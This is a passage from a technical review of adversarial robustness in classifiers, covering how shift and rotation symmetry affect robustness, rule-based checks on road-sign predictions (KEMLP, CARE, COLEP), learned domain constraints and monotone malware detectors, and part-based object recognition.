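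Without any symmetry, the best classifier puts all its weight on the pixel that contains the dot. The white dot scores 1 and the black dot −1, so the margin is 2. An attacker has to turn the dot grey to reach the boundary, and the image then belongs to neither class.

Now suppose the classifier must also give the right answer for every cyclic shift of the two images. A white dot at pixel $i$ scores $w_i$, and a black dot at pixel $j$ scores $-w_j$. The lowest white score is therefore the smallest weight, $w_{\min}$, and the highest black score is $-w_{\min}$, which makes the margin $2w_{\min}$. Since $d$ squared weights have to sum to 1, the smallest weight is at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, and it reaches this value only if all the weights are equal. So

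$$\text{margin} \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With equal weights, the score is just the sum of the pixel values divided by $\sqrt{d}$, and the classifier measures nothing but average brightness.

The same restriction applies to any pair of images. Over all $d$ shifts of an image, each pixel value meets each weight exactly once, so the average score is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s} w\cdot x^{s} = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

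where $x^s$ is the image after shift $s$. The arrangement of the pixels has dropped out, and only their total remains. The margin between two classes cannot exceed the difference between these averages. If two images have the same average brightness, no linear classifier can separate them in all positions, however different they look.

For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28 and the margin falls from 2 to 0.07, so each image lies 0.036 from the boundary. An attacker can cover that distance by darkening every pixel by 1/784, about a sixth of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The dot looks just as white to a person, but the classifier labels it black.

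Networks can draw curved boundaries, so they need not be this fragile. A classifier could, for example, add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels. This rule ignores the dot's position and gives 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. An attacker would have to change the image by about 0.71 to fool it, whatever the image's size. But the networks that Singla and colleagues trained did not learn such a rule. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel and no built-in symmetry, withstood changes of nearly 1, while a shift-invariant convolutional network withstood only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as the linear calculation predicts. The team also proved, under certain assumptions, that training infinitely wide two-layer networks leads to a flat boundary based on average brightness. The fragility therefore comes from the symmetry together with the tendency of training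 to settle on a simple boundary.

### Shift invariance on real images

The most convincing test on real data comes from Singla and colleagues, who trained networks with a single convolutional layer on MNIST. To vary the symmetry and almost nothing else, they changed only how far the image wrapped around at its edges. The network with no wrapping, which was equivalent to a fully connected one, kept its answer after a random shift 18% of the time, compared with 98% for the network with the most wrapping. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to projected gradient descent, whether the attack was limited by straight-line distance or by the change to each pixel.

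The team also compared different kinds of network. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, fully connected networks were about as accurate as shift-invariant ones on unaltered images and more robust to attack. On photographs of house numbers, ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on unaltered images but less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a fully connected network kept their answers after a shift about 35% and 29% of the time, compared with over 75% for the ResNets. These two networks were less accurate than the ResNets on unaltered images, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet and two vision transformers were likewise less shift-invariant and more robust than the other convolutional networks.

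These larger comparisons are weaker evidence because AlexNet differs from a ResNet in depth, age and many other ways, any of which could affect robustness. None of the networks had a defence, so the results show only which of them fail faster.

Singla and colleagues then asked when the effect should occur, using artificial signals of 2,000 values. In one dataset, each class contained random signals at right angles to one another. Shifting such a signal creates a new, unrelated pattern, so invariance forces the network to cope with many more directions. In the other, the classes were waves of different frequencies, and a shifted wave is only a mixture of the sine and cosine waves already in its class. The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example:

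| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

For waves, the shift-invariant network was two or three times as robust as the fully connected one. Waves of every frequency have an average value of zero, so a linear shift-invariant classifier could not have separated the classes. The shift-invariant network must have learned a curved boundary, which lay farther from the data than the fully connected network's. Shift invariance can thus increase or reduce robustness, depending on what the shifts do to the data.

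Based on a further dataset, the team tentatively suggests that the number of directions matters less than the margin. Adding a common component to all the signals in a class pushed the classes apart and made a fully connected network more robust. With the largest common component, the distance was almost the same for 50, 100 and 200 signals per class (0.181, 0.181 and 0.170).

Kamath and colleagues had reported a similar loss of robustness for rotations in 2020. According to Singla and colleagues, Kamath's team used augmentation to make both ordinary and group-equivariant convolutional networks more rotation-invariant, and found that both became less robust to adversarial examples.

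### Rotation-equivariant networks that seem to resist attack

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion. They added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to small convolutional networks, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, an ordinary network kept 2.5% accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack. Adding a scale-equivariant branch raised this to 21.3%, a rotation-equivariant branch to 24.7%, and both together to 29.6%. With changes of up to 0.04, the network with both branches kept 6.0% accuracy.

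Their highest figures come from a ten-layer network in which every convolutional layer was equivariant to quarter-turns. They compared it with an ordinary network that had undergone adversarial training, again on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change per pixel value | Equivariant network, one-step attack | Equivariant network, projected gradient descent | Adversarially trained network, projected gradient descent |
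|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| 0.03 | 67.1% | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 60.2% | 37.8% | 42.1% |
| 0.10 | 44.9% | 12.5% | not given |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.03 is slightly below the usual 8/255. An undefended network normally scores about 0% at that limit, so 52.4% from a change of architecture alone would be remarkable. It would exceed the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network now scores on RobustBench.

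The test was too weak to establish this. Wang and colleagues used only the one-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and they don't state the number of steps for the latter. They did not run AutoAttack or design an attack for their own networks. The eye-movement defence of Fort and Lakshminarayanan also did well under ordinary projected gradient descent, until adapted attacks removed most of its apparent robustness. The equivariant network may not be masking its gradient in the same way, because the many-step attack did better than the one-step attack, as it should, and the network has no random components. But these figures don't show how much robustness would remain under stronger attacks.

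One of their results is also hard to reconcile with a general benefit. They attacked images from CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of ordinary damage, such as fog, blur and changes in brightness. At a limit of 0.01, the network with a rotation branch averaged 13.6% and the ordinary network 7.3%. The network with both rotation and scale branches, the most robust of the five main designs on undamaged images, averaged only 3.0%.

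### What the theory covers

Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument gives little reason to expect equivariance to protect against pixel changes. They prove that in an equivariant network the gradient has the same length at an image and at each of its rotated copies. All the copies are then equally robust, but this could mean that all of them are fragile. For example, the invariant dot classifier treats every position of the dot alike, and a tiny change makes it fail at every position.

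Another of their theorems splits a small change to the image into two parts:

$$\delta = \delta_G + \delta_\perp$$

The part $\delta_G$ points along the symmetry, as a very slight rotation would, and $\delta_\perp$ is the rest. The theorem states that the gradient varies far more under $\delta_\perp$ than under $\delta_G$, and Wang and colleagues accept that the network remains susceptible to changes along $\delta_\perp$. The proof, however, shows only that the symmetry places no limit on the effect of $\delta_\perp$.

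Nearly every pixel attack consists of $\delta_\perp$. A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 directions, and at most four of them come from shifts (two), rotation (one) and scale (one). Quarter-turns account for none, because turning a picture by 90 degrees is never a small change. In the designs with parallel branches, only the first layer contains the symmetry, so the theorems do not apply to the whole network. If these networks are more robust, the cause is probably a side effect of the new layers, such as smoother filters. Adding similar layers without the symmetry could test this.

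### Why the results disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies tested different attacks. Michaeli and Soudry, and Dumont and colleagues, tested attacks that shift or rotate the image, against which an invariant network has a built-in advantage. Singla, Kamath, Wang and their respective colleagues tested changes to pixel values, and a network's invariance does not directly imply anything about its robustness to those.

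The two studies also used different baselines. Singla and colleagues mostly compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones. Wang and colleagues started from a convolutional network, which already had most of the shift invariance that Singla's group blames for reduced robustness, and added layers that handle rotation and scale. Both findings could therefore be correct, with shift invariance reducing robustness and rotation-equivariant layers increasing it.

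Kamath's and Wang's results conflict directly, since both groups studied rotation and pixel attacks. This may be because Kamath's group trained on rotated images, so their networks had to fit many more patterns, whereas Wang's group changed the layers. But the results on waves and random signals show that whether invariance helps or hurts robustness can depend on the data, and Wang's results have yet to be tested against a stronger attack. For now, the evidence that invariance can reduce robustness to pixel changes is stronger than the evidence that it improves it.

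Training against both kinds of attack doesn't remove the tension either. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) tested networks against pixel changes, rotations and shifts, and combinations of these. The best general method was less robust than networks specialised for each setting, except in one setting that combined a pixel attack with rotation and shift.

Even for shifts, the exact form of the symmetry matters. When a camera moves, new scenery enters at one edge of the picture, whereas a cyclic shift fills that edge with what left at the opposite one. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (Michaeli, Maron and Soudry, 2026) studied this with the smaller alias-free network. The network was trained with an extra signal marking the position of each part of the image, which breaks the symmetry but makes training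 easier. In one version the signal was faded out before testing, and in another it was kept.

The version that kept the signal was slightly more accurate on unshifted ImageNet photographs, at 71.4% compared with 71.1%. Random cyclic shifts lowered its accuracy to 70.3% and left the other version at 71.1%. When an attacker chose the cyclic shift, the version with the signal did much worse than the other. The difference was much smaller when the attacker moved a cropped view of the photograph, or shifted it by a fraction of a pixel and filled in the new values by interpolation. These shifts are closer to the ones a camera produces, and exact cyclic invariance does not cover them.

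Michaeli and Soudry's earlier paper reported that alias-free networks were considerably more robust than similar transformers to realistic shifts. This is compatible with the 2026 finding, because both versions in that comparison had alias-free layers. The practical benefit probably comes from handling fine detail more carefully when the resolution changes, rather than from making a nearly exact symmetry exact.

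### Molecules and graphs

Photographs have only approximate symmetries, because they have edges and a natural upright position, but other kinds of data have exact ones. A molecule is the same molecule after any rotation, and renumbering the people in a network of friends doesn't change the network. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) argue in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that such data needs a different definition of robustness, because the usual one measures both the input and the output wrongly.

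Consider a graph, meaning a set of points with links between some of them, with three points and one link. A computer stores it as a list of which numbered points are linked. If the link joins points 1 and 2 in one file and points 2 and 3 in another, the files differ by one deletion and one insertion, but the graphs are identical apart from the numbering. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore measure the distance after the best possible alignment:

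$$\hat d(x,x') = \min_{g\in G} d_{\text{in}}(x,\, g\cdot x')$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ is the ordinary distance and $g$ ranges over all the symmetries, which in this case are all renumberings. The distance between the two files is now 0. The distance between any two graphs is the graph edit distance, which is the number of links one has to add or remove to make them match.

The output needs a similar correction. Suppose a model predicts the force on each atom of a molecule. If the molecule turns, the forces have to turn with it, and a model whose prediction stayed constant would be wrong. Schuchardt and colleagues call a prediction robust if

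$$d_{\text{out}}\left(f(x),\; g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x')\right) \le \delta$$

for every symmetry $g$ and every $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. To check one case, one changes the molecule slightly, rotates it, computes the forces, rotates them back by $g^{-1}$, and compares them with the original prediction. They may differ by no more than $\delta$.

Checking every rotation or renumbering this way would be infeasible, but an equivariant model makes it unnecessary. For such a model, $f(g\cdot x') = g\cdot f(x')$, so undoing $g$ on the output gives $f(x')$, and the condition reduces to the ordinary one without any symmetry. An existing certificate for small changes then also covers every rotated or renumbered version of the changed input. The model still needs some other way to withstand the small changes.

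The designer has to know that the task has the symmetry being built in. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that a rotation-invariant distance may suit pictures of cell nuclei but not handwritten digits, because it would treat a 6 and a 9 as the same. For digits, a certificate based on this distance would prove that the classifier is excessively invariant.

The team used randomised smoothing to obtain certificates for many kinds of model. This method adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers. Similar inputs produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, which provably limits how much the combined answers can differ. The noise must not favour any direction, or the smoothed model would lose its rotation symmetry. With suitable noise, two networks that recognise objects from sets of points in space remained over 80% accurate, and their certificates hold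 for any ordering of the points.

For molecular forces, the team smoothed a rotation-equivariant model on eight collections of molecular configurations. The proven limits on how much the predicted forces could change were on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's ordinary test error. These limits hold for every orientation of the molecule, but they cover changes in its shape only for displacements of at most 2 femtometres, which is about a fifty-thousandth of the length of a carbon-hydrogen bond and far less than atoms normally vibrate.

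## Checking road-sign predictions against logical rules

A logical rule can expose a classifier's wrong answer. Stop signs are octagonal, so if a classifier calls a round speed-limit sign a stop sign, an octagon detector could reveal the mistake. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind for road signs, called KEMLP. On stop signs with adversarial stickers, KEMLP raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. But the paper's white-box attacks targeted only the main classifier, not the detectors that check it.

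### Sufficient and necessary properties

A property is necessary for a label if everything with that label has it, and sufficient if nothing else does. A German sign for a 50 km/h limit has a round red border, which is necessary but not sufficient, since the sign for 20 km/h has the same border. The digits "50" are sufficient. In the KEMLP experiments, an octagonal border was both necessary and sufficient for a stop sign, because every stop sign had one and none of the other 11 types of sign did.

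When a detector for a sufficient property fires, that is evidence for the label, but when it doesn't fire, that is little evidence either way. Gürel and colleagues call this kind of detector permissive. They call a detector for a necessary property preventative, because it gives evidence against the label when it doesn't fire and little evidence when it does.

KEMLP gives every rule a weight, and also gives one to the main classifier's answer. It scores each possible answer by adding up the weights of the rules that the answer satisfies, and makes the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", this simplifies to

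$$\ln\frac{P(\text{stop})}{P(\text{not stop})} = b + w_*(2s_*-1) + \sum_{i} w_i s_i - \sum_{j} w_j (1-s_j)$$

Here $s_*$ is the main classifier's answer, $s_i$ is the output of the $i$-th detector for a sufficient property, and $s_j$ is the output of the $j$-th detector for a necessary one. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each $w$ is a weight, and $b$ accounts for how common stop signs are.

Suppose the main classifier has a weight of 2, there is one octagon detector of each kind with a weight of 3, and $b$ is 0. These weights are invented. The table works through four cases:

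| Sign and attack | Main classifier | Sufficient-property detector | Necessary-property detector | Sum | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, main classifier fooled | no | yes | yes | −2 + 3 − 0 = 1 | 73% |
| Stop sign, one detector fooled too | no | no | yes | −2 + 0 − 0 = −2 | 12% |
| Speed-limit sign, main classifier fooled | yes | no | no | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 27% |
| Speed-limit sign, one detector fooled too | yes | no | yes | 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 | 88% |

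The rules correct the main classifier in the first and third cases. In the other two, fooling one detector is enough to restore the wrong answer. The second detector can't correct the prediction for the stop sign in the second row, because a detector for a necessary property can only lower the probability of "stop".

### How the team built the detectors

Gürel and colleagues used 12 of the 43 sign types in GTSRB and wrote one rule of each kind for every type. The finished system has 19 networks: the main classifier, 17 yes-or-no detectors and a digit reader.

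GrabCut, an older image-processing program that is not a neural network, first separates the sign from its background. Some detectors then receive only the pixels of the border, while others receive only a drawing of the edges inside the sign, which shows its digits or arrows. The team trained detectors for sufficient and necessary properties with different penalties, so that those for sufficient properties seldom give false positives and those for necessary properties seldom give false negatives.

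The main classifier is almost always right on ordinary photographs, so training would have given it nearly all the weight and made the rules useless. To prevent this, the team reversed the main classifier's answer at random on a share of the training examples. That share is in effect a guess about how often the system will be attacked.

### What a larger number of detectors should achieve

The team also proved a bound for an idealised case. There are $n$ detectors of each kind, all equally good. A detector gives the evidence it should with probability $\alpha$ and gives the same evidence wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ (an error rate here, not the size of a change). The main classifier is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on attacked ones, so it contributes nothing. Then

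$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \exp\left(-2n(\alpha-\varepsilon)^2\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 5 (ten detectors in all), the bound is about 92%. One step of the published proof seems to miscount the $2n$ detectors as $n$. Correcting this removes the factor of 2 from the exponent and lowers the bound to 71%. The exact accuracy in this example is still 92%, even if every tie counts as an error.

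The slip matters much less than the assumptions that the detectors' errors are independent, given the true label, and that the detectors stay equally informative under attack. The first assumption is doubtful for KEMLP because GrabCut prepares the input for every detector, so a mistake there could mislead many of them together. If all five detectors of each kind always erred together, they would be no more useful than one of each, and the accuracy would be 56% instead of 92%.

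The bound is also weak for the real system, which has only one rule of each kind for each type of sign. With $n = 1$, the same error rates give a guarantee of only 39%. The actual detectors may be much better than that, and rules about other signs help to exclude wrong answers, but the theorem does not explain the results below.

### Results on road signs

The best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 5% to 87.5%, comes from 40 stop signs. With stickers on the signs, the main classifier recognised 2 and KEMLP recognised 35. With so few images, KEMLP's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers in earlier work to fool the main classifier. Gürel's team added them to the images digitally, so the test did not cover changes in viewing angle or light.

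Every image in this test showed a stop sign, so the test could not check whether the system also detected stop signs where there were none. The improvement over other defences is also smaller. A classifier trained to withstand small rectangular patches recognised 36 of the 40 signs by itself and all 40 with the rules added.

The tests with small pixel changes are more informative, as they used 3,888 images of all 12 types. The table gives accuracy at a limit of 8/255, first for the main classifier alone and then with the rules:

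| Main classifier | Unaltered images | Attack on the main classifier | Attack on a copy of the main classifier | Attack on a copy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% → 98.3% | 43.1% → 71.8% | 68.0% → 79.5% | 60.5% → 76.2% |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | 93.7% → 96.8% | 71.8% → 81.6% | 89.0% → 90.2% | 87.1% → 89.4% |
| Adversarially trained at 16/255 | 84.5% → 94.7% | 71.9% → 85.6% | 82.0% → 86.5% | 81.5% → 86.4% |

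With the rules, the ordinary classifier matched the adversarially trained one at 71.8% accuracy under attack and was more accurate on unaltered images. However, the comparison is biased towards the rules, because the attack on the adversarially trained classifier used the whole model, while the attack on KEMLP used only one of its 19 networks.

The main attraction of rules is that they seem to help with many kinds of change. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered the classifier's accuracy on images with altered contrast from 57.6% to 32.0%, and adding the rules to the adversarially trained classifier raised it to 66.7%. The octagon rule also applies to foggy images without anyone having to anticipate fog. Against an attack that covers the sign in artificial fog, the rules raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 34.2% to 62.8%.

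The figures are somewhat too favourable because the team tried 11 values for the assumed share of attacked inputs and reported the best one for each group of tests: 0.4 for the stickers, 0.8 for the white-box attacks and 0.2 for the copies. Someone who installs such a system has to choose one value in advance. With the value fixed at 0.5, the team still found a clear advantage over the range of attacks, so picking the best values doesn't explain the whole gain.

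### An attacker who also targets the detectors

Gürel and colleagues could not run an ordinary white-box attack on all of KEMLP because part of the system has no gradient. Instead, they trained a single network to imitate the whole system's answers and attacked that network. It had the same design as the main classifier, with no GrabCut step or octagon detector, so nothing steered the attack toward changes that fool those parts. With the ordinary classifier, this attack did less damage to KEMLP than the direct attack on the main classifier, leaving accuracy at 76.2% rather than 71.8%.

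The team points out that the gains show the same trend in the black-box tests, which suggests that gradient masking is not their only source. That inference is reasonable for the main classifier, but it does not show how well the detectors would withstand an attack that followed their gradients.

An adaptive attacker would look for a change that fools the main classifier and also keeps the relevant detector from responding. GrabCut's missing gradient makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The attacker can use a smooth approximation of GrabCut to compute the direction of each step, or leave the sign's outline alone and attack the networks that run after it is found. Gürel and colleagues show examples in which GrabCut and the edge drawing still work on attacked images, but those attacks were designed to fool the main classifier, and disturbing the outline would not have helped.

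If an attack on the ten detectors lowers $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, the published guarantee falls from 92% to 33%. If the attack makes $\alpha$ equal to $\varepsilon$, the guarantee is zero. If it reverses them, so that $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, the system is right about 2% of the time, and adding more detectors of the same kind makes it worse. The published figures therefore measure how well rules correct the errors of one attacked classifier, and are probably well above the system's robust accuracy.

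### Certificates for classifiers combined with rules

A certificate removes the need to choose which attacks to try, provided that it also covers the detectors. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) worked on such certificates before KEMLP appeared, in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, and the two teams shared two members. Their pipeline consists of "sensors", networks that each output a probability, and a reasoning step that combines the probabilities using weighted rules. They call the pipeline robust if no change to the input within a given distance can move the final probability by more than a stated amount.

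The proof has two stages. The first applies randomised smoothing to each sensor. If the sensor's average output over the noisy copies is $p$ for the original image, then for any altered image within a straight-line distance $r$ it is a number $p'$ with

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \le p' \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A sensor that outputs 0.9 can thus fall no lower than 0.61 when $r$ equals $\sigma$, but it can fall to 0.24 when $r$ is twice as large.

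The second stage finds the worst final answer over all combinations of sensor outputs in these ranges. Yang and colleagues proved that this is, in general, at least as hard as computing the pipeline's answer. For Markov logic networks, a common way to combine weighted rules, computing that answer is already usually infeasible when the set of rules is large. Their method works when the set is small enough for an exact calculation. It gives a limit that the true worst case cannot be worse than, though the true worst case may be better.

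They tested it on photographs of 18 kinds of primate from ImageNet, with 25 sensors for the species and for groups such as "ape" and "monkey". The rules stated which species belong to which group and which groups exclude each other. With changes of up to 0.25 and noise of the same strength, the pipeline gave certified correct answers in 85.0% of cases when the attacker could affect a tenth of the sensors, compared with 53.1% for a smoothed model without rules. When the attacker could affect half the sensors, the figures were 60.3% and 52.4%.

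These conditions would be hard to meet in a real attack. All 25 sensors receive the same photograph, so altering it changes the input to all of them, and the experiment did not test that case. In a second experiment, on stock-market news, the team attacked every sensor, but did so by lowering the sensors' confidence directly, without altering any text.

Another limit is that a rule can catch an error only when the wrong label and the true one differ in a property that the rule mentions. If an attack causes a gorilla to be labelled a siamang, which is a lesser ape, the label conflicts with the sensor for "great ape". Labelling the gorilla a chimpanzee causes no conflict, because both are great apes.

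### CARE and the size of the gains

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, made the approach practical for much larger sets of rules. They trained a graph network, whose connections follow the rules, to approximate the slow exact calculation. They also simplified the certificate by smoothing the whole pipeline as if it were a single classifier. The noise enters the image before any sensor sees it, so the proof covers an attacker who knows every part and changes the one image that they all share. If the pipeline gives one answer on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share $p_B$, no change shorter than

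$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. With shares of 90% and 10% and noise of strength 1, $R$ is 1.28.

The table compares the certified accuracy of CARE with that of the best earlier method on four tasks:

| Task | Permitted change | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal (AwA2) | L2 distance of 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
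| 50 five-letter words (Word50) | L2 distance of 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | L2 distance of 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious and harmless PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The gain on road signs, the example that motivated much of this work, is barely one point. Rules have little to correct when the main classifier is already good. They help most when the other properties nearly determine the answer. For instance, if an attack makes one letter of a five-letter word unreadable, the other four are usually enough to identify which of the 50 words it is.

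For the animals, CARE had 163 sensors and 1,590 rules. Most of the rules connect a species with an attribute, such as "a raccoon is furry". An L2 distance of 2.0 is small for these photographs, which have 150,528 values each. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value shifts by little more than one step out of 255.

Much of the gain on this task is present even without an attack. With the same heavy noise and no attack, CARE classified 87.0% of the images correctly, compared with 62.2% for the best earlier method. This lead of about 25 points is roughly as large as the lead at a distance of 2.0. CARE therefore seems mainly to be better at recognising animals in very noisy pictures, and the certificate turns this into robustness. The improvement still matters, because smoothing can only certify what a classifier recognises through the noise.

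It is less clear that the rules produced this result. A network trained on the attributes as well as the species, but without the reasoning step, had a certified accuracy of 34.0% at a distance of 2.0, so the extra labels alone don't explain it. Simply combining several models doesn't explain it either, since that reached 26.8%. But CARE's graph network learns from the correct labels as well as from the rules, so it could have learned a good way to combine 163 sensors that depends little on the rules.

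### COLEP, and how strongly to trust a rule

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies rules to conformal prediction, in which a classifier outputs a set of possible labels that includes the correct one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and attacked images don't.

Their worked example shows how a rule's weight affects the result. An attack makes a classifier 90% confident that a speed-limit sign is a stop sign, while the octagon detector correctly reports a probability of 0. With a weight of $w$ on the rule that stop signs are octagons, the corrected probability is

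$$\frac{0.9}{0.1\,e^{w}+0.9}$$

The team set all weights to 1.5 in their experiments, which gives a 67% probability of "stop sign". The rule lowers the system's confidence, but "stop sign" remains the more probable answer unless the weight is above 2.2. If the attack also raised the octagon detector's output to 0.5, the corrected probability would be 85%, almost as high as without the rule. A very large weight would make the rule nearly absolute, but then any mistake by the octagon detector could overrule a correct main classifier.

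Hand-written rules can also be wrong. Kang and colleagues give "speed-limit signs are square" as an example of their rules for GTSRB. GTSRB contains German signs, and German speed-limit signs are round. This may be only a slip in the description, but a weighted rule like that would count against correct predictions.

COLEP's evaluation has one important advantage over KEMLP's, because it ran projected gradient descent against the complete system, including the rules and detectors. The attacks could change each image by an L2 distance of up to 0.25, and the tests covered road signs, CIFAR-10 and the animal photographs. Under attack, fewer than 90% of ordinary conformal prediction's sets included the correct label, while COLEP stayed above 90% on all three datasets. Its certified coverage, meaning the proven minimum share of sets that contain the correct label, was also higher than an earlier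 smoothing method's, especially at a distance of 0.5.

Coverage is easier to achieve than accuracy, since a set that lists every label always contains the right one. Kang and colleagues also measured the size of the sets and report that the rules eased the trade-off between size and coverage. This is good evidence that rules can still help when the attacker knows about them. It doesn't show that KEMLP's 72% would hold under the same kind of attack, because COLEP smooths its networks, allows for the worst-case change when it calibrates its sets, and aims for coverage rather than accuracy.

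### Rules that need no learned detector

Any program that detects an octagon in a photograph can make mistakes, but in other kinds of data a program can check a rule exactly. A record of network traffic, for example, includes a field for the protocol the connection used. Markers called TCP flags exist only in TCP, so a record that has them but lists UDP as its protocol can't describe real traffic. A filter can reject such a record with certainty, and no small change to the input can make the filter misread the protocol field.

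*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) studies such rules in network-intrusion and phishing detection. A program learns the rules from data, so nobody has to write them by hand. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real example violates. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features and two observations, one with both features absent and one with both present. The first observation rules out "at least one is present", and the second rules out "at least one is absent". The remaining rules require the features to be either both present or both absent.

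Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the learned rules. Attackers can adapt, though, and the team built a solver to do this. It takes an example that breaks the rules and changes more features until the example complies or reaches the limit on permitted change. Many attacks failed at this step, and enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy by up to 34%. Attackers seem able to alter far fewer features freely here than in images, where almost any combination of pixel values is valid.

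Rules learned from data can capture accidental patterns, the problem that rules were meant to solve. If the two features in the example always occurred together by chance, the filter would reject legitimate inputs. Sheatsley and colleagues describe a trade-off between rules strict enough to exclude every invalid input, which overfit the training data, and looser rules, which let some invalid inputs through. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) trains networks that express their decisions as logical formulas. In its image example, a formula equates "wolf" with the presence of snow and a tree, which reflects a bias in the photographs rather than a fact about wolves. A person can at least read such a formula and remove it.

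A rule can also be part of a classifier's structure, as in the malware detectors that Incer and colleagues proposed in 2018. Suppose a detector adds up weights for a file's features and blocks the file if the total exceeds 1. An action that runs when the file opens might have a weight of 3, and each keyword common in harmless files a weight of −0.5. An attacker who adds five such keywords brings the total down to 0.5, and the file passes. Biggio and colleagues attacked linear PDF classifiers this way in 2013.

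The remedy is to require that the score never falls when a feature appears. If every feature present in file $x$ is also present in file $x'$, then

$$f(x) \le f(x')$$

For a sum of weights, this means no weight may be negative. If the detector blocks a file, it will then keep blocking it no matter what or how much the attacker adds. The guarantee requires no norm ball or separate detector, and it holds even if the attacker knows every weight.

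The guarantee covers only added features. An attacker who can rewrite the malicious part of the file and remove the features that reveal it may still evade detection. The requirement may also reduce accuracy on ordinary files, because the detector can no longer treat any feature as a sign that a file is harmless. By contrast, CARE's rules for PDF files include features typical of harmless files. Its certificate covers both additions and removals, but only up to a fixed number of features. With a limit of seven, it holds for little more than half of the files.

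## Recognising objects by their parts

A classifier can also use knowledge about objects by first finding an object's parts and then identifying the object from them, as people may do. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise most objects from a small set of simple shapes called geons, such as blocks, cylinders and cones. He estimated that about 36 geons are enough, much as about 44 speech sounds are enough to form all English words. The arrangement of the parts also matters, since a cylinder with a curved handle is a cup if the handle is on the side and a pail if it is over the top.

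In this theory, the visual system first extracts edges and detects properties that rarely arise from a chance viewpoint, such as straightness, symmetry and parallel lines. It splits the object where the outline bends sharply inwards, matches each piece to a geon and compares the arrangement with those in memory. Colour and texture have only a secondary role. Two or three geons are often enough to recognise an object. Macmillan's *Support for Biederman’s recognition-by-components theory*, a textbook figure, shows an aeroplane that is still recognisable with two of its nine components. It also reports that people recognised incomplete line drawings only if the joins between components remained.

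Biederman meant the theory to explain the first, quick categorisation of a single object, usually at the level of "giraffe" or "typewriter". ImageNet often requires finer distinctions, such as those between its more than one hundred breeds of dog, which all have the same parts in the same arrangement.

Mumuni and Mumuni argue that reasoning from parts makes biological vision hard to fool with attacks that alter only part of an object. If a classifier worked the same way, an attacker might have to disrupt its recognition of several parts and their arrangement at once. This argument applies best to stickers and patches, because an attack within a norm ball can change every pixel and so affect all the parts together. Designers of part-based classifiers have mostly tested them against norm-ball attacks.

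### How ROCK turns parts into a label

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier on Biederman's theory and called it ROCK. It learns from images in which people have outlined and named the parts, such as "bird head" and "bird torso". It classifies a new image in five steps:

1. A segmentation network, which labels regions of an image, divides the picture into 28 × 28 cells. For each cell, it estimates the probability of background and of every part of every class.
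2. For each class in turn, the program considers only that class's parts. It gives each cell the most probable one, or marks it as background if background is at least as probable as all of them together.
3. It keeps the largest connected patch of each part and discards stray cells.
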